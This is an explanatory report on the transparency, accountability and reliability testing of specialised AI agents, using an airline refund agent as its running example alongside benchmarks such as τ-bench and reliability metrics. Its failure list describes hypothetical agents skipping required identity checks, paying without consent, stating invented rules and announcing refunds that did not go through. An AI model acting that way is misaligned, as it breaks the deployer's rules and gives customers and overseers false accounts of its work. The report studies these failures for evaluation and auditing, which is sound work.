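# Transparency and accountability of domain-specific AI agents, and how they are measured

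## What a specialised AI agent is and what accountability asks of it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and using software tools until it has completed a task. A domain-specific or specialised agent does one kind of work, such as issuing refunds or renewing prescriptions, using the documents, tools and rules of that field. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent to deal with its customers, patients or cases. Transparency concerns what people can find out about the agent's decisions, and accountability concerns who answers for those decisions when they go wrong.

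Such agents are already used in many fields. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. They found deployed agents in 26 fields, most commonly technology, finance and corporate services. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, and 40% served outside customers.

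### From language model to agent

A language model is a statistical model trained on very large amounts of text. It produces text in response to text, so it can answer a question about refunds, but on its own it cannot look up a booking or move money. In a January 2026 report, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, described how developers add such abilities by connecting the model to databases, memory and other software through which it can affect the outside world.

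In practice, the deployer adds instructions, a search step and tools to the model. The instructions come before every conversation and set out the agent's role and the rules it must follow. Researchers call these rules the policy. The search step retrieves relevant documents, such as the conditions of a particular ticket, and copies passages from them into the model's input. Tools are ordinary software functions, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. The model writes a call to a tool, and the surrounding software runs the function and returns the result as text.

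The loop ties these together. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe one turn of it at step *t*. The agent receives an observation Oₜ, which is only part of the state of the world: what the customer has typed or what a tool has returned, never the whole database. It updates its memory Mₜ from the old memory, the new observation, its previous reasoning and the feedback from its last action. The model then produces some reasoning Zₜ, and from that an action Aₜ:

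Zₜ ~ P(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ)

Aₜ ~ π(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn from". Both the reasoning and the action are samples from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different steps on different occasions. The action changes something in the environment, the agent receives feedback, and the next turn begins. The second formula also includes the assumption that the reasoning shapes the action, which has to be tested in any real system.

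The loop can be simple for a customer-service agent. Under the instructions printed in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026), the agent may either message the customer or call one tool on each turn. The trace is the step-by-step log of those messages, calls and results.

Language models sometimes make things up. When a chatbot does this, the reader sees a false statement and may or may not believe it. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that if the model can also act, an invented fact can lead it to take a wrong action.

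### What specialisation changes

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) separates general-purpose from domain-specific agents by the scope of their tasks. A general-purpose agent such as ChatGPT's agent mode or Claude Code does open-ended work and has broad tools to match, such as web access or the command line. A domain-specific support agent for an airline can look up tickets and issue refunds but has no tool for browsing the internet or running arbitrary code.

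Most of this specialising happens around the model, which usually stays as its developer shipped it. In 14 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the team used an off-the-shelf model with no further training, and in 16 the team fixed the sequence of work in advance. One system that prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and the model can make choices only within each stage. Among the surveyed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. These figures describe 2025, and the step limits in particular may have loosened since.

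The policy defines much of what a specialised agent must do. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers of an invented shop and an invented airline. Under the airline's policy, reprinted in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), the agent must list the details and obtain an explicit yes before changing a booking, and must refuse requests that the policy does not allow. In the successor test, τ²-bench, the airline policy is 1,313 words long and comes with 14 tools, according to *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026); the policy for a telecom company is 3,715 words long.

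Some of these rules are also built into the software, while others exist only as text. If the agent in *τ-bench* tries to use a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool rejects the request with an error. The baggage allowance appears only in the policy, so the agent has to work out the number of paid bags and enter it. Hong and colleagues describe an airline agent that could cancel a flight the passenger had already flown, because the rule against it was only in the instructions. They judged that ordinary software could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in the three benchmarks they analysed, nearly always with simple checks. For the rest, the deployer depends on the model to follow its written instructions.

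A narrow job makes it easier to check whether an agent followed the rules, which is one part of accountability. For example, it is much easier to tell whether a refund broke a fare rule than whether a general assistant behaved sensibly. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirement. Most of those gave no rules at all, and the rest gave goals such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". The few benchmarks with verifiable rules all dealt with domain-specific agents.

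In older automated decision-making, a simple credit-scoring algorithm applies the same formula to a fixed set of facts about each applicant and returns a number, which a loan officer then acts on or ignores. Anyone who disputes the score needs the inputs, the formula and the result. An agent collects its own inputs through conversation and search, picks its next step as it goes, and may carry out the decision itself, so money may move before any investigation starts. The ICO similarly contrasts agents with traditional software, which typically follows a fixed way of solving a problem, and warns that understanding an agent's actions may take an intensive investigation of logs.

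### A refund of $240

Suppose a passenger buys a $240 ticket one evening and asks the airline's chat agent for a refund the next morning. Under the airline's policy, the agent must verify identity before any refund, pay only what the fare rule allows, and state the amount and get the passenger's agreement before paying. The fare rule allows a full refund within 24 hours of booking. If the agent handles the request correctly, it verifies the passenger's identity, reads the fare rule, confirms the amount with her, refunds $240 to the original card and tells her it has done so.

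Each step can fail:

1. **The request.** The customer may have the facts wrong, or may be lying. *MemComposer* (2026) lists typical false claims by simulated airline customers, among them a membership tier or insurance they do not have and a cancelled flight that never existed. An agent that accepts such a claim without looking up the booking goes wrong from the start.
2. **The identity check.** The agent may skip it, or accept a name and booking reference that a stranger could have copied from a boarding pass. The money, or the passenger's personal data, then goes to the wrong person.
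3. **The fare rule.** The search may return the rule for a different fare, or last year's version. The model may misread the right one and count the 24 hours back from departure. It may also find nothing and state a plausible rule anyway.
4. **The payment.** The agent may pay the wrong amount, or pay before the passenger has agreed. If the first call to the payment tool times out, it may try again and pay twice.
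5. **The message.** The agent may quote a different sum, or announce a refund after the payment tool has returned an error. *MemComposer* also counts it as a fault to offer a voucher that the customer did not ask for or that the policy does not allow.

Some of these failures do not show up in the accounts. If the agent skips the identity check and the customer is who she claims to be, the ledger shows the same $240 as after a correct run. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own test, which scores a run on the final state of the database and on whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. An agent can break the policy by processing a return without asking for confirmation and still get a perfect score.

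### Accountability and its neighbours

Transparency is the extent to which outsiders can learn what an agent is, what it did and why. For the passenger, this includes knowing that she is dealing with an AI agent and, if it refused her, knowing why.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether an agent complied with policy and who is responsible if it did not. A system is auditable when it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. The paper sets five conditions for the evidence, including recoverable actions and protection against tampering, and argues that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

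Nian and colleagues say that checking a rule against the record can give three results: comply, violate or undecidable. Suppose the airline's log records every payment but has no field for identity checks, and no other entry shows whether they happened. The rule "verify identity before any refund" is then undecidable for every refund, however many events the log holds. Nian and colleagues prove the general point, which they concede is not deep, that nobody can decide a rule from the record if it depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains.

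Responsibility is also usually divided among several components and organisations. A passenger's request may pass through the agent and the payment tool to an outside card processor, perhaps with a human approval on the way. A double payment could occur because the model issued two calls or because the processor executed one call twice, and no one can tell which happened from a log that records only the last step. The airline wrote the policy, but another firm may have built the agent and a third may have trained the model.

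Several familiar safeguards serve related purposes but do not provide accountability in this sense. Observability tools show an operator that a refund call took place, but they often do not record its approval or protect the log from later changes. Software that blocks forbidden payments prevents harm, but the payments it allows still need a trace. Alignment, the effort to make a model behave as intended, makes a bad refund less likely but provides no evidence about any particular refund.

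The claim that accountability requires auditability is somewhat circular, because Nian and colleagues define accountability so that the auditor must reach the verdict from the record alone. In the looser, more common sense, an airline can be accountable even with a very poor log, because a court could order it to repay the passenger without anyone reconstructing the tool calls. Nian and colleagues' formal treatment also covers only rules that a machine can check, which excludes a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

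Reliability concerns how an agent behaves over many runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering and divide it into four parts:

- consistency, meaning that the same refund request gets the same treatment each time;
- robustness, meaning that performance holds up when the passenger rephrases the request or a tool times out;
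- predictability, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right;
- safety, meaning that the harm stays limited when it does fail.

They keep all four separate from accuracy. Two agents may each handle 80% of requests correctly, but one always fails on the same kind of ticket while the other fails at random. A deployer can route those tickets to staff only in the first case. Usage varies, however. Pan and colleagues use the older engineering definition, the probability of failure-free operation for a given period in a given environment. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

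Compliance is narrower and means keeping to the policy. *CAST* (2026) instructs an AI grader to treat skipping a required authentication or confirmation, or taking an action that the policy forbids in the circumstances, as violations. A merely poor choice of tool does not count. Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance as the share of tasks with no violation, so an agent that handles 970 of 1,000 refunds without one scores 0.97. A consistent agent can still score badly. For example, one that always pays the right amount but never makes the required identity check breaks the policy every time.

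The law requires more of this for some uses than for others. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties, including record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. These are AI in certain regulated products and AI for the sensitive uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which include recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage but not airline refunds. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

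There are five main views on how to hold an agent like the airline's to account:

- Measure its behaviour, by running it through many test refunds and counting how often it gets the outcome right and keeps to the policy.
- Require reasons that people can check against the booking and the fare rule.
- Require a trustworthy record, from which an auditor can later reconstruct the refund.
- Name a person or firm that must answer for what the agent does, whatever the log contains.
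- Give outsiders enough access to audit it, since the airline and its suppliers have a stake in the result.

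## Why a specialised agent's decisions are hard to see into

Much of the later writing on opaque automated decisions draws on Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, which used spam filters and handwriting recognition as examples. Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. First, companies and governments may keep an algorithm secret on purpose. Second, most people lack the training to understand the code even when they can see it. Third, a learned model combines so many variables at once that even its engineers may be unable to explain a decision in terms a person would accept as a reason.

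All three apply to the airline's refund agent. But Burrell's examples each classified a single item. An agent takes many steps, reads text that the customer never sees and acts in other companies' systems. Several firms usually share the work of building and running it.

### Inside the model

A language model computes each word from billions of numbers that its developer set during training. The developer's engineers can inspect every number, but none is labelled, and working out what even a few of them do takes research. If an agent tells a passenger that her $240 ticket is non-refundable, nobody can look up the reason in the model.

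Researchers built tools for explaining automated decisions well before agents existed. For a credit score, such a tool can estimate how many points each input added or subtracted. This works because one set of inputs leads to one output. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) surveyed this literature in *Transparency in Agentic AI* and concluded that existing methods mostly explain isolated steps of an agent's work and cannot trace responsibility across the whole process.

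Suppose the refusal took six calls to the model. In the second call, the agent searched for the fare conditions and got the rule for a different fare. It applied that rule correctly in the remaining four. A tool that explains only the last message would correctly attribute it to the retrieved rule but miss the mistake in the search.

Different people also want different things from an explanation. An engineer repairing the agent needs to see its intermediate states, while a customer, according to Raza and colleagues, wants to know why she got this result, how the agent arrived at it and what it means for her. A complete technical account of the six calls might satisfy the engineer without telling the passenger whether she can still get her money.

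### Instructions and documents out of view

When an airline's agent refuses a passenger's request, the cause may well be in text that anyone could read if they had it. But the passenger sees only the conversation, not the airline's instructions, the passages the search returned or the results of the tool calls.

Suppose the airline adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to offer a voucher before it mentions a cash refund. Two customers with the same type of ticket would get different treatment if one contacted the agent before the change and the other after, and neither could find out why. The employee who handles a complaint may not know either, if another department wrote the line.

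This kind of opacity is much easier to fix than the model's. The airline could show a complainant or an investigator the instructions in force on the day and the passages that the search returned, provided that its logs had kept both.

### Actions in other firms' systems

When the agent makes the refund, the card processor sends back only a short message such as "accepted". Only the processor's records show whether the money reached the card.

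The other firm may see just as little. If the agent also has to cancel a hotel room that the passenger booked with her flight, and uses the hotel's website, the hotel may have no way of knowing that software made the cancellation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. Seven agents had published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, while six presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would.

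Only one product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests with a cryptographic signature that the receiving site can verify against a published key. Without a signature or similar identifier, a hotel that disputes a cancellation may find that the agent's visit looks exactly like a person's in its log.

### Runs that do not repeat

Engineers who investigate a fault in ordinary software usually start by making it happen again. With an agent this often fails, because the model draws each step from a probability distribution. Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check in 3% of runs, and an engineer repeats one suspect request ten times. The chance that all ten repeats include the check is

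0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about three times in four the engineer sees nothing wrong. Even after 50 repeats the chance of seeing no failure is still about 22%.

An engineer can reduce the variation by setting the model to always choose the most probable word. But that does not restore the booking database as it stood on the day, or a version of the model that its provider has since replaced. Testers have worked out measures that use repeated runs to estimate how often an agent goes wrong, but such runs are a poor way to find out what happened to one passenger.

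### One agent, several firms

Few firms that offer agents train their own language models. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and only the leading AI laboratories and Chinese developers used their own. A business may add another layer by building its specialised agent on a software company's platform, which itself runs on someone else's model.

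HubSpot's Breeze, one of the three products that Staufer and colleagues studied more closely, shows how knowledge about an agent is divided. HubSpot sells software for marketing, sales and customer service. Its business customers create an agent by filling in a template of instructions, without writing code. The customer decides whether the agent's actions need human approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run in the background without it. The platform automatically selects the model, which is always from OpenAI.

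HubSpot and the customer therefore each build part of the agent, and neither can fully see or control the other's part. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use the template, and customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The customer is responsible for most safeguards specific to its agent, because the platform limits behaviour mainly through user roles and tool permissions.

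If the airline had built its refund agent this way and the agent began counting the 24 hours back from departure, the cause might be the airline's wording of the fare rule, a conflicting sentence in the template, or a change in the model. An investigator would need material from three companies to tell which. The AI Agent Index website concludes more broadly that no single entity bears clear responsibility in such chains. This describes the investigator's difficulty well, though it may go too far as a statement about the law.

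A single company could sometimes investigate most of an agent's failure. OpenAI, for example, controls both the model and the surrounding software of ChatGPT Agent and can see the setting in which it runs. But it has little control over the outside tools and websites the agent uses.

### What vendors keep to themselves

Vendors have some of the information that outsiders lack but do not publish it. The AI Agent Index is the most systematic attempt to measure this. From 95 candidates, Staufer and colleagues selected 30 products: 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a web browser and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. For each product they filled in 45 fields, ranging from the company's legal form to how a user can stop the agent, for a total of 1,350 entries.

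The entries rely only on public information, such as documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and not on tests of the agents' behaviour. A second annotator reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields (56%) across the 30 products. Business platforms had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 products, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four products had a published safety report on the agent itself, rather than the underlying model. Developers reported capability benchmark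 scores for nine.

The Index also covers what an agent's user can see. Ten products provided detailed traces of the agent's actions and reasoning, and another six showed a summary of the reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached their request limit. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer can follow an individual run.

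An empty field means that the annotators found no public information. The vendor may have run the test and kept the result private, or may show it to large customers under a confidentiality agreement. The Index describes products as of 31 December 2025, and some vendors will have published more since.

A larger limitation is that the Index leaves out specialised agents. Products had to be capable of general-purpose work, which ruled out agents that only do legal analysis or coding, and they had to be publicly available, which ruled out companies' internal tools. An airline's refund agent would fail the first test. The Index does cover some of the platforms on which businesses build such agents, and those platforms have the most empty safety fields of any group. Nobody seems to have counted what the businesses themselves disclose about the finished agents. Staufer and colleagues knew of no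 comparable scheme for documenting agents apart from their own and its 2024 predecessor. They checked their candidates against AIAgentsList.com, which lists more than 600 "agentic" systems and products, but that list is far less detailed than the Index, which has 45 researched fields for each agent.

Burrell mentioned two reasons for corporate secrecy that still apply. A firm wants to protect its advantage over competitors, and people who know how a filter works can get round it. If the airline published the exact circumstances in which its agent accepts a refund claim without further checks, fraudsters could tailor their claims to fit. Burrell also mentioned that companies may use secrecy to hide discrimination or the evasion of rules. The fear of fraud is a good reason to keep detailed instructions from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold the share of test refunds that the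 agent got wrong, or to refuse to show the instructions to an investigator who is bound to confidentiality.

Vendors commonly offer evidence of compliance with general business standards. Of the 30 products in the Index, 25 had at least one such standard documented, so most came with some compliance paperwork but no published safety results. One of the most common documents is a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's report on a service company's internal controls, though people often call it a certificate. It uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months.

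A clean Type 2 report on the refund agent's platform would be good evidence that the vendor restricts which employees can open booking data and reviews software changes before releasing them. These controls matter because the agent handles personal data and money. But the auditor does not normally run test refunds through the agent and compare the results with the fare rules, so an agent that skips the identity check in 3% of runs could operate for years on a platform with clean reports. Similarly, HubSpot's documentation for Breeze lists SOC 2 among its compliance certifications and mentions that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but gives neither the method nor the results of that test.

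### A label for medical software, and its removal

For a time, the United States required disclosure about specialised AI tools in health care. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies the software in which hospitals keep patient records. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a 2024 rule known as HTI-1 required certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users a set of facts about that tool.

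There were 31 of these "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They included who had built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it had learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. Like one, they described the product in general, so a doctor could learn, for example, that a sepsis alert performed poorly in children, but not why it had gone off for a particular patient.

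In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the labels, mainly because they seemed to go unused (Federal Register, 2025). It had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened one of the attributes, and software developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to do so. ONC had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now found no research showing that the labels had improved anyone's choice.

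The developers also complained to ONC that the requirements were costly and held back innovation. They called it "simply unacceptable" that certified record software had to meet strict rules while medical AI sold by many other technology companies did not. ONC conceded that its limited legal powers prevented it from treating similar products alike.

There is little evidence either that the labels are used or that they are not. They had existed for less than a year when ONC proposed removing them, and hospitals have no obvious reason to report that staff have opened one. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the labels were intended for the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, not for bedside clinicians. Such a team could consult a label before buying a tool and later compare the tool's performance with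 the vendor's description. The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer, although extending the labelling duty to the other companies would address it as well as abolishing the labels would.

ONC went ahead and published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. The rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 ONC had proposed, but it abolishes the labels completely. It also ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that this ends federal certification checks on whether developers monitor a tool for changes in its performance over time. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not just from abolishing the labels. The EHR Association (2026), which represents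 developers of record software, was still studying the rule on the day of its release but was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit office, GAO. The duty to provide the labels formally remains until then. Afterwards, a hospital that wants the same information will have to require it in its contract with the vendor and ask again whenever the model changes. Many of these tools also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's medical-device reviews. In Nonalgorithmic's interpretation, this leaves the federal rule against discrimination as the only national requirement for them.

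Public bodies that deploy AI can be secretive too. Medicare is running a pilot called WISeR in six states, where AI helps decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment before patients receive them. In the pilot's first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over late decisions, apparently wrong denials and an unfinished website, but did not tell the public. The details came out in October 2026 because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had sued for the records.

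### Too few people who can check

Even a complete trace needs a reader who knows the field. Anyone with the fare rule and a clock can check a $240 refund. Checking a prescription renewal takes a pharmacist or a doctor, and checking a summary of case law takes a lawyer, who may have to read the cases and spend nearly as long as writing the summary would take. When Burrell wrote about missing skills, she meant the ability to read and write code. For specialised agents, the scarce skill is often knowledge of the field, and tracing a wrong dose back to a bad search result takes some of both.

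The Medicare records illustrate how much can depend on these reviewers. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians therefore approved about 22 of the 38 requests in every 100 that the software had left unapproved. The software was not necessarily wrong in those 22 cases, since it may be right to pass doubtful cases to a clinician. But without the review, those patients would have gone without an approval that a clinician thought they should have. The vendors' pay depends partly on the savings from denials, so they have little financial reason to look for such patients themselves.

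## The view that agents should be judged by measured behaviour

Opacity matters less if the airline can test how well its agent works. The airline could run thousands of test refunds through the agent and count how often it paid the wrong amount, paid the wrong person or broke a rule. On this view, a low enough failure rate justifies using the agent, even if no one can explain its decisions.

Medicine has long accepted treatments that are shown to work, even when nobody knows how. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report* that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that nobody is sure even now why lithium steadies mood. Doctors had good reason to prescribe both because patients got better. London concluded that medical AI should be judged the same way, and that insisting on explainable systems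 could harm patients if those systems were less accurate. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods are a poor guide to whether a doctor should trust a particular prediction, and they recommended thorough validation instead.

Aviation goes further and sets numerical limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No manufacturer could show this by test flights alone, because being 95% confident that failures are rarer than one in *n* requires about 3*n* trials without a failure, or three billion flight hours in this case. Certification also relies on evidence about the design, including a requirement that flight-critical software behave deterministically. Refunds need a much less extreme target. If the agent handled 3,000 test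 refunds without breaking a rule, the airline could be 95% confident that the agent breaks rules in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, provided that the test requests resemble the real ones.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a drug stays the same after its trial, while an agent may change. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, any claim of reliability depends on a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence for the exact system in use. If the airline edits the agent's instructions or its supplier replaces the model, the airline has to retest whatever the change may have affected. A failure rate also describes the agent as a whole, so a passenger who was refused a refund cannot learn from it whether her refusal was a mistake.

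### How τ-bench scores a run

τ-bench, the test with an invented shop and an invented airline, makes this kind of testing cheap enough to repeat. Yao and colleagues wrote 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, one language model plays the customer and another runs the agent. The customer model has a private instruction that sets out who it is and what it wants. The agent has the policy and the tools but can see the database only through tool calls.

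In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The correct run makes exactly one change to the database, the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

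r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the correct one and r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required information. Each is otherwise 0, so the agent must get both right to pass.

This method works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times with an early agent, checked the tasks it rarely or never solved, and rewrote ambiguous instructions. After that, no human had to grade the conversations. In 2024 a retail run cost about 61 cents, so 3,000 runs would have cost about $1,800.

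Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the instructions to test whether agents were using it. In the shop, where most rules are common sense, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. In the airline, where the rules on baggage and fares are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The weaker GPT-3.5's success rate hardly fell in the airline, because it had solved few of those tasks even with the policy. Whether an agent applies the rules therefore affects its score, although an agent can still pass after skipping a step that doesn't change the database.

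### One success or eight in a row

Researchers who test AI-written programs often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This suits a programmer who can run ten candidate programs and keep the one that works. An airline's AI agent gets only one attempt with each passenger, and the airline needs it to succeed for every passenger who makes the same request. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

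If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds in four of five runs. The five runs form ten different pairs, and both runs succeed in six of them, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

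The two measures move further apart as *k* grows. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time in independent attempts,

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

while pass@8 is almost exactly 1. An agent that looks nearly perfect on one measure gets through eight attempts without a failure less than half the time on the other.

The 43% figure holds only if every task has the same 90% chance of success. An agent with the same average that always succeeded on nine tasks in ten and always failed on the tenth would have a pass^8 of 90%. GPT-4o fell between these patterns in 2024. It solved about 61% of retail tasks on average, which would give a pass^8 of 2% if all tasks were equally hard for it. Its actual pass^8 was just under 25%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

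*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, distinguishes the two patterns by dividing pass^k by the average success rate. With *k* = 8, the first of the two 90% agents scores 0.48 and the second scores 1. If an agent's ratio is high, the airline can route its failures to staff.

Researchers have since extended τ-bench to other fields. τ-trait, one of the benchmarks used in *CAST*, adds 18 telecom tasks and 20 telehealth tasks and gives the simulated customers different personalities. A third version of the original benchmark, τ³-bench, adds banking and spoken conversations.

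### Twelve measures of reliability

Pass^k shows whether an agent repeats its successes. It does not measure what happens when a customer rephrases a request, whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong, or how much damage its failures cause. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics for these questions, grouped under their four parts of reliability. Each metric is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

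**Consistency** has four metrics. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way:

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task *t* that succeeded. Four successes in five runs give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. Five successes and five failures both give 1, because the metric is meant to be separate from accuracy. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, until four readers noticed the mistake.

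Two more metrics compare the agent's actions between runs, one by how often each type of action occurs and the other by the order of the actions. The order metric counts the insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose the agent verifies the passenger, reads the fare rule, confirms the amount and pays. If it reads the rule before verifying her on the next run, the two runs have an order consistency of 0.5. The result is also 0.5 if it instead pays before confirming the amount, although the first swap is harmless and the second breaks the policy. The last consistency metric measures how much cost, time and other resource use vary between runs.

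**Robustness** compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones. For prompt robustness, GPT-4o writes five rephrasings of each task, with typos, abbreviations and the other habits of real customers. The score is

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1)

where Acc₀ is accuracy on the original wording and Acc_para is accuracy on the rephrasings. An agent that falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. The other two metrics use the same ratio. For one, the testers make tool calls fail at random, with a probability of 20%, for example by a timeout or a server error. For the other, they change the format of the data, so that a departure time of "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" or a field has a slightly different name.

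**Predictability** is about the agent's confidence. After each task, the agent reviews its own run and gives a number from 0 to 100 for how sure it is that it succeeded. Calibration measures whether these numbers match its success rate:

P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b/N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

The testers sort the N runs into groups of similar confidence. Group *b* has n_b runs, an average confidence of c̄_b and a success rate of ȳ_b. Discrimination, the second metric, is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. The Brier score combines the two:

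P_brier = 1 − (1/T) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence for task *i* and yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Two agents might each get 70 of 100 refunds right. The first reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is a perfect 1, but its confidence can't be used to find the 30 wrong refunds, and its Brier score is 0.79. The second reports 95% on the refunds it gets right and 30% on those it gets wrong. Its calibration is only 0.875, but its Brier score is 0.97, and the airline could catch every mistake by having staff check the low-confidence refunds.

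**Safety** has two metrics. Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule:

S_comp = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[vᵢ = ∅]

where vᵢ is the set of rules that the agent broke in run *i*, and the bracket counts 1 if that set is empty. Harm severity looks only at the runs with a violation:

S_harm = 1 − E[wᵢ | vᵢ ≠ ∅]

The weight wᵢ is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the worst violation is of low, medium or high severity, and E is the average. GPT-4o acts as the judge, reading the whole trace and deciding what counts as a violation and how severe it was, so any mistakes it makes affect both scores.

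Take an agent with a compliance of 0.97, whose 30 violations in 1,000 refunds comprise 24 of low severity, four medium and two high. The average weight is 10/30, so harm severity is about 0.67. Rabanser and colleagues combine the two into a safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1:

R_Saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm) = 1 − 0.03 × 0.33 ≈ 0.99

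The airline would probably care more about the two serious cases than about the 0.99.

### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Their protocol called for five runs of each task. One benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 questions for general assistants require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The other was the airline section of τ-bench, cut to 26 tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

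Accuracy rose steeply over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved clearly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but stagnated on GAIA and got worse in some recent models. Most agents handled failing tools well but lost accuracy, in some cases a lot, when the same request was reworded. Agents also tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order.

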